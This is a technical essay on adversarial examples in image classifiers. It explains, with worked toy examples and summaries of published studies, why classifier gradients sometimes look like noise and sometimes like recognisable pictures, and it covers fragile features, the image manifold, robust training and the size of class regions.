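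An invented example shows how far the two directions can differ. Suppose images have only two features, shape and texture, and apples and pears are equally common. The average apple is at (0.5, 0.05) and the average pear at (−0.5, −0.05), with shape listed first. Around these averages, the features vary independently and normally, with variance 1 for shape and 0.01 for texture. Each average is half a standard deviation from zero in both features, so shape and texture are equally informative. A classifier can reach 69% accuracy using either feature alone and 76% using both.

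The ideal classifier adds up the evidence from both features:

ln [ p(apple|x) / p(pear|x) ] = 2 × (0.5 × shape / 1 + 0.05 × texture / 0.01) = shape + 10 × texture

In (shape, texture) coordinates, the classifier's gradient points along (1, 10), which is 79° away from the difference between the average apple and the average pear, (1, 0.1). An attack that starts from the average pear and follows the gradient until the classifier is 99% sure of "apple" ends at about (−0.44, 0.50). The shape is still almost that of an average pear, and the texture is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for apples. The result looks nothing like an apple, but the classification is correct because such an image, if it ever occurred, would be far more likely to be an apple than a pear.

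An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 can make the textures of the two classes identical by lowering every apple's texture by 0.05 and raising every pear's by the same amount. The attacker can reduce the difference in shape by only a tenth. The best linear classifier under this attack therefore ignores texture.

| Classifier | Gradient direction | Angle to the class difference | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
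|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal without an attacker | (1, 10) | 79° | 76% | 62% |
| Best linear classifier under attack | (1, 0) | 6° | 69% | 67% |

The robust classifier's gradient points almost exactly in the direction from pears to apples, although it wasn't trained to generate images. Its robustness lowers its accuracy by seven percentage points.

Random noise has a similar effect. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features hides more of the texture than of the shape, and turns the ideal gradient from (1, 10) to (1, 2.1). With a standard deviation of 1, the gradient becomes (1, 0.2), close to the class difference. This may partly explain why classifiers trained on noisy images, including the multi-resolution one, have more recognisable gradients. The units in the example are arbitrary, so we can't use it to predict how much noise a real classifier needs.

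### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Real photographs seem to contain many features like the texture in this example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary classifiers are fragile because they use such features. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they count a feature f as useful if it agrees with the label on average, and as robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change δ:

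useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

In the fruit example, the value for texture is 0.05 without an attacker and 0 with one, so texture is useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for normally distributed data when the attacker can change each input only by a limited Euclidean distance. Training against this attacker makes the classifier rely less on directions in which the data vary little, and in the worst case its gradient aligns better with the line between the class averages.

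They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training a network on labels that look wrong to a person.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and attack the image slightly so that the classifier reports that class.
3. Replace the image's correct label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

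When Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Random guessing would get 10% right. The attacks were too small to change what the images showed, so the network must have learned mostly from the added patterns. The researchers acknowledge that a little visible information can leak through in this version.

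In a stricter version, each class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shape of a dog would then classify real dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless the static contained information about the classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) found similar evidence on CIFAR-100. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, they started from random images and followed the gradient of a class's logit on an ordinary ResNet-18. The results were noisy, but a separately trained network assigned 59.47% of them to the intended class, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training the ResNet-18 with a penalty on large input gradients made the images smoother, though still not realistic, and raised the figure to 80.07%, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 78.01%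 to 76.60%.

The brittle ResNet152 may therefore have learned patterns that distinguish apples in CIFAR-100 photographs but that people do not notice, even though attacks on it produce static. The recognisable pictures show that visible features have more influence on the multi-resolution classifier's gradient, at least along the path the optimiser took, but that classifier may still use fragile features too.

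Some static may carry no such information. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights instead of patterns in the data. Readers cannot tell which kind a noisy image is by looking at it. Testing it on separately trained networks can help, because a pattern in the data is more likely to affect them too.

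### A boundary that clings to the photographs

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, attribute the static to the shape of the decision boundary. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they lie on or near a curved surface, the image manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Training uses only images on or near this surface. They argue that the boundary first moves close to the whole surface and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

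If so, the shortest way to change a photograph's class is to move it off the surface. A change at right angles to the surface looks like noise because it does not turn a cat into anything else that a camera could record. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so an image has to move further off the surface to change class. The gradient then points partly along the surface, in directions that produce changes people can recognise.

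Shamir and colleagues observed both stages in small networks with two or three input values. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. This distance was already small before training, but it fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as they had predicted.

Their evidence that attacks leave the surface is weaker than it looks. They approximated the surface around each CIFAR-10 image with an autoencoder, a network that here compresses an image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. About 97% of an attack's squared length was at right angles to this approximate surface. But the surface covers only 128 of the 3,072 possible directions, so a random change would have about 96% of its squared length outside it. On ImageNet and on handwritten digits, attacks left the surface slightly less than random changes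 would. The measurements therefore fit gradients that are mostly unrelated to the surface about as well as gradients that point away from it.

Shamir and colleagues also forced some attacks to stay on the autoencoder's surface. On CIFAR-10, these attacks had to be about six times as long as unrestricted ones, but the changes made visual sense. One attack towards "bird" recoloured an airplane and shortened its wings. The ordinary network's gradient thus has a small component with some visible meaning, normally hidden by much more noise. However, the autoencoder is partly responsible for the effect, because moving along its surface mainly produces picture-like changes.

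The model also suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment. The attacks shift every image across the old boundary, and the new network's boundary forms close to the shifted images. Dimples that fit the new labels then bring this boundary back to nearly the old position, so the network classifies ordinary photographs correctly. Shamir and colleagues say that this need not contradict the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since directions off the surface may correspond to fragile features.

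The two accounts differ more clearly on adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues think it teaches the network to rely on different features, whereas Shamir and colleagues think it leaves the boundary much the same apart from deeper dimples. Shamir and colleagues leave open why attacks often carry over between different networks. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. In tests with five network designs, they found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned best from relabelled images.

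### Robustness to changes that leave the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect the image manifold to aligned gradients more precisely. They compare a classifier's response to random noise u with its response to u_off, the part of the noise that leaves the manifold. If f is one of the classifier's outputs and g its gradient, with g_off the part of g that points off the manifold, then for very small noise

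E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] = |g_off|² / |g|²

If a classifier's output hardly changes when the input moves off the manifold, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold. These are two descriptions of the same property, so neither explains why training produces it.

They propose, but have not proved, that this results from the training objective. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell photographs apart. It can lose sensitivity in the other directions without becoming less accurate on photographs.

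The tests used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with several kinds of robust training and an autoencoder with 128 dimensions. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than to equally large noise along it. As the training was strengthened, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity to noise along the manifold also fell, and so did accuracy. This fits the paper's finding that alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness.

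Another experiment added the letter A above or below each handwritten digit, with no relation to the correct answer. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary network less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the view that a good gradient leaves out anything that does not help identify the class. An ideal classifier's gradient also does this, because anything unrelated to the class cancels in Bayes' identity.

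They further suggest that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie among the changes that carry information about the class. The fruit example counts against this. Texture carries as much information as shape, so (1, 10) satisfies their condition but looks nothing like the difference between a pear and an apple. To predict recognisable pictures, a condition must also exclude informative patterns that people overlook.

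### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret raise a more basic objection to reading anything into certain gradients. Take any function h of the image and add it to all the logits:

z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + h(x), for every class k

Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it adds ∇ₓh to the gradient of each logit, and ∇ₓh can be any pattern. Someone could therefore add a picture of an apple to these gradients, or hide an existing one under noise, without changing any prediction.

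*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an ImageNet network. The experiment altered the network without changing its probabilities, then drew heatmaps of the parts of an image that supported the answer. Heatmaps based on logits were badly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image, while those based on probabilities did not change.

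The objection does not apply to the CIFAR-100 gallery, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With the extra function, the loss for target class t is

L̃ₜ = −(zₜ + h) + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + h) = −zₜ − h + h + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = Lₜ

The loss is the same for every image, so its gradient is too. The gradient formula gives the same result because the weights pₖ − 1[k = t] sum to zero, so the total weight on h is zero.

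Other evidence is more open to this objection. Kaur and colleagues drew their pictures with the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju also used gradients before the softmax when they measured alignment, and their main CIFAR-10 comparison added up the gradients of all ten logits, a sum that the predictions don't determine at all. A similar comparison with only the predicted class's logit gave the same overall result, but the objection applies to it as well. Their noise experiments are safer because they define the classifier's outputs as probabilities. The results based on logit gradients can't rule out a misleading extra function in the networks, but they don't show that there was one.

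Cross-entropy gradients have a milder weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a very fine ripple in the loss can change the gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss itself. For example, adding a wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The noise inside the multi-resolution classifier would largely average out such a ripple over 400 steps, so the ripple is unlikely to explain the gallery.

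### The size of a high-confidence region

Another way to study what a classifier has learned is to measure the region of images that it confidently assigns to a class. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph of a different class and let the optimiser change it only by mixing in a limited number of random patterns. They added patterns until the optimiser could reliably reach 50% probability for the target class. Subtracting the number of patterns needed from 3,072 gives their estimate of the region's effective dimension.

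The estimates were above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class with an ordinary ResNet, and were similar on CIFAR-100. Combining about 70 random patterns was therefore enough to turn a photograph of one class into an image that the classifier confidently assigned to another. On average, 72 random patterns can reproduce only about 2% of the squared length of any given change, which is far too little to draw an apple. The resulting images must look like the original photograph covered in static, so an ordinary classifier's "apple" region contains vast numbers of images without apples.

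These dimensions describe how widely a region extends. Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above the threshold.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used a different method. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave the target class more than 90% probability. They repeated this many times and measured how the finished images varied, using the participation ratio

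d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th of their 3,072 principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary along a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally along all of them. For real photographs of one class it was about 10.

They examined 18 networks, and the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. They also looked at individual images from four of the networks.

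| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | none | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| 60.04% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

Attacking the network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable from random noise. Aggarwal and colleagues obtained recognisable changes from much less robust networks, but they started from photographs. The starting image matters, and a grey square may be an easier start than random noise because the optimiser has no static to remove.

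Salvatore and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are fragile because their class regions fill almost the whole space of images, so that every image is close to every class. Their measurements support this less directly than the researchers suggest, because the ratio partly measures how near a class region is to random noise. The search stops at 90%, so if a slight change to the starting noise is enough to reach that level, the finished images keep nearly all of the noise's variation and the ratio is close to 3,072. Some of the reported link between dimension and distance therefore comes from the method itself.

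Their geometric model also does not fully explain attacks at the usual bound of 8/255 per pixel value. It represents a class region as a random ellipsoid, and the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only 3.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Fort and colleagues that networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and other image corruptions. A large region around the correct class can protect a photograph from random changes, while large regions for the other classes give an attacker more places to aim for. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension of the regions, perhaps because an image then has to lie in the confident regions of most of the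 networks.

### A recognisable picture and a nearby boundary

The multi-resolution classifier gives recognisable pictures, yet adaptive attacks within 8/255 fool it most of the time. Both can be true because the two kinds of attack change the image by very different amounts. In Euclidean distance over all 3,072 pixel values, a change within 8/255 is at most 1.7, while a picture drawn from grey can be up to 27.7 from its starting point. The classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel, which moves an image by only about 0.1 or 0.2 along any single direction, so the noise does not necessarily hide a fragile feature that an attack can change by 1.7.

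An invented score illustrates this. Let a be the amount of an apple-like pattern added to a photograph and b the amount of a static-like pattern, both measured by length and at right angles to each other. The classifier reports "apple" when the score is positive:

S = a/2 + 3 tanh(b) − 2

The tanh function rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1, so the static can add at most 3 to the score. Compare this with a second classifier in which the effect of the static never levels off:

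S′ = a/2 + 3b − 2

| Change to the photograph | S, static levels off | S′, static keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| Static of length 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Apple pattern of length 1.7 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Gradient followed until the score is 5 | 8 of apple, 3 of static | 0.4 of apple, 2.3 of static |

Both classifiers have the same gradient at the photograph, (0.5, 3), which is mostly static, and a small amount of static fools both. But continuing the optimisation to a high score produces a grainy apple on S and almost pure static on S′. Robustness depends on how much the first small changes raise the score, whereas the picture depends on what still raises it after those early gains run out.

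The example shows only that the combination is possible, because real networks have many static-like directions and their effects may interact. Nobody has measured whether fragile features level off this way in the multi-resolution classifier. One could test this by measuring how much of the change is fine static and how much is broad shapes at each of the 400 steps. The coarse copies in the classifier's input also favour broad shapes, so the comparison would need a network without them.

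### What a single path leaves out

Each picture in the gallery is the end of one path through the space of images. A picture of an apple proves that the classifier's "apple" region contains at least one image that resembles an apple and that gradient descent can reach it from grey. We can't tell from it how many other images in the region resemble an apple. All four pictures of each class start from the same grey square, so they cover only a small part of the region.

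Fort and Lakshminarayanan infer from the pictures that noise-like images which strongly activate the classifier are at least much harder to find. That is true of their procedure, but a different search may find them easily. With CLIP, the search method clearly matters. When Salvatore and colleagues followed its gradient from random noise, all the images they show looked like noise, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Direct Ascent Synthesis produced recognisable scenes with models of the same kind, so the regions that match a text can evidently contain both noise-like and recognisable images.

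The number of regions around a single image may also be enormous. *Multi-attacks* (2023) reports that adding one change to more than 100 ImageNet photographs at once could give each a different class chosen in advance. If there are C classes and one change can control the classes of n photographs, a rough counting argument suggests about Cⁿ distinct confident regions around each image. With 1,000 classes and 100 photographs, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions, and a path of 400 steps could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

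Fort and colleagues' random-pattern method could test the multi-resolution classifier more thoroughly. A few dozen random patterns can't be combined into a picture of an apple. If mixing them still produced confident "apple" predictions under many draws of the classifier's noise, the classifier's "apple" region would contain many unrecognisable images as well as those in the gallery. If the method needed many hundreds of patterns, the region would be much narrower than an ordinary network's, and the gallery's pictures would be more representative of it. Salvatore and colleagues did not include this classifier among the 18 networks they measured.
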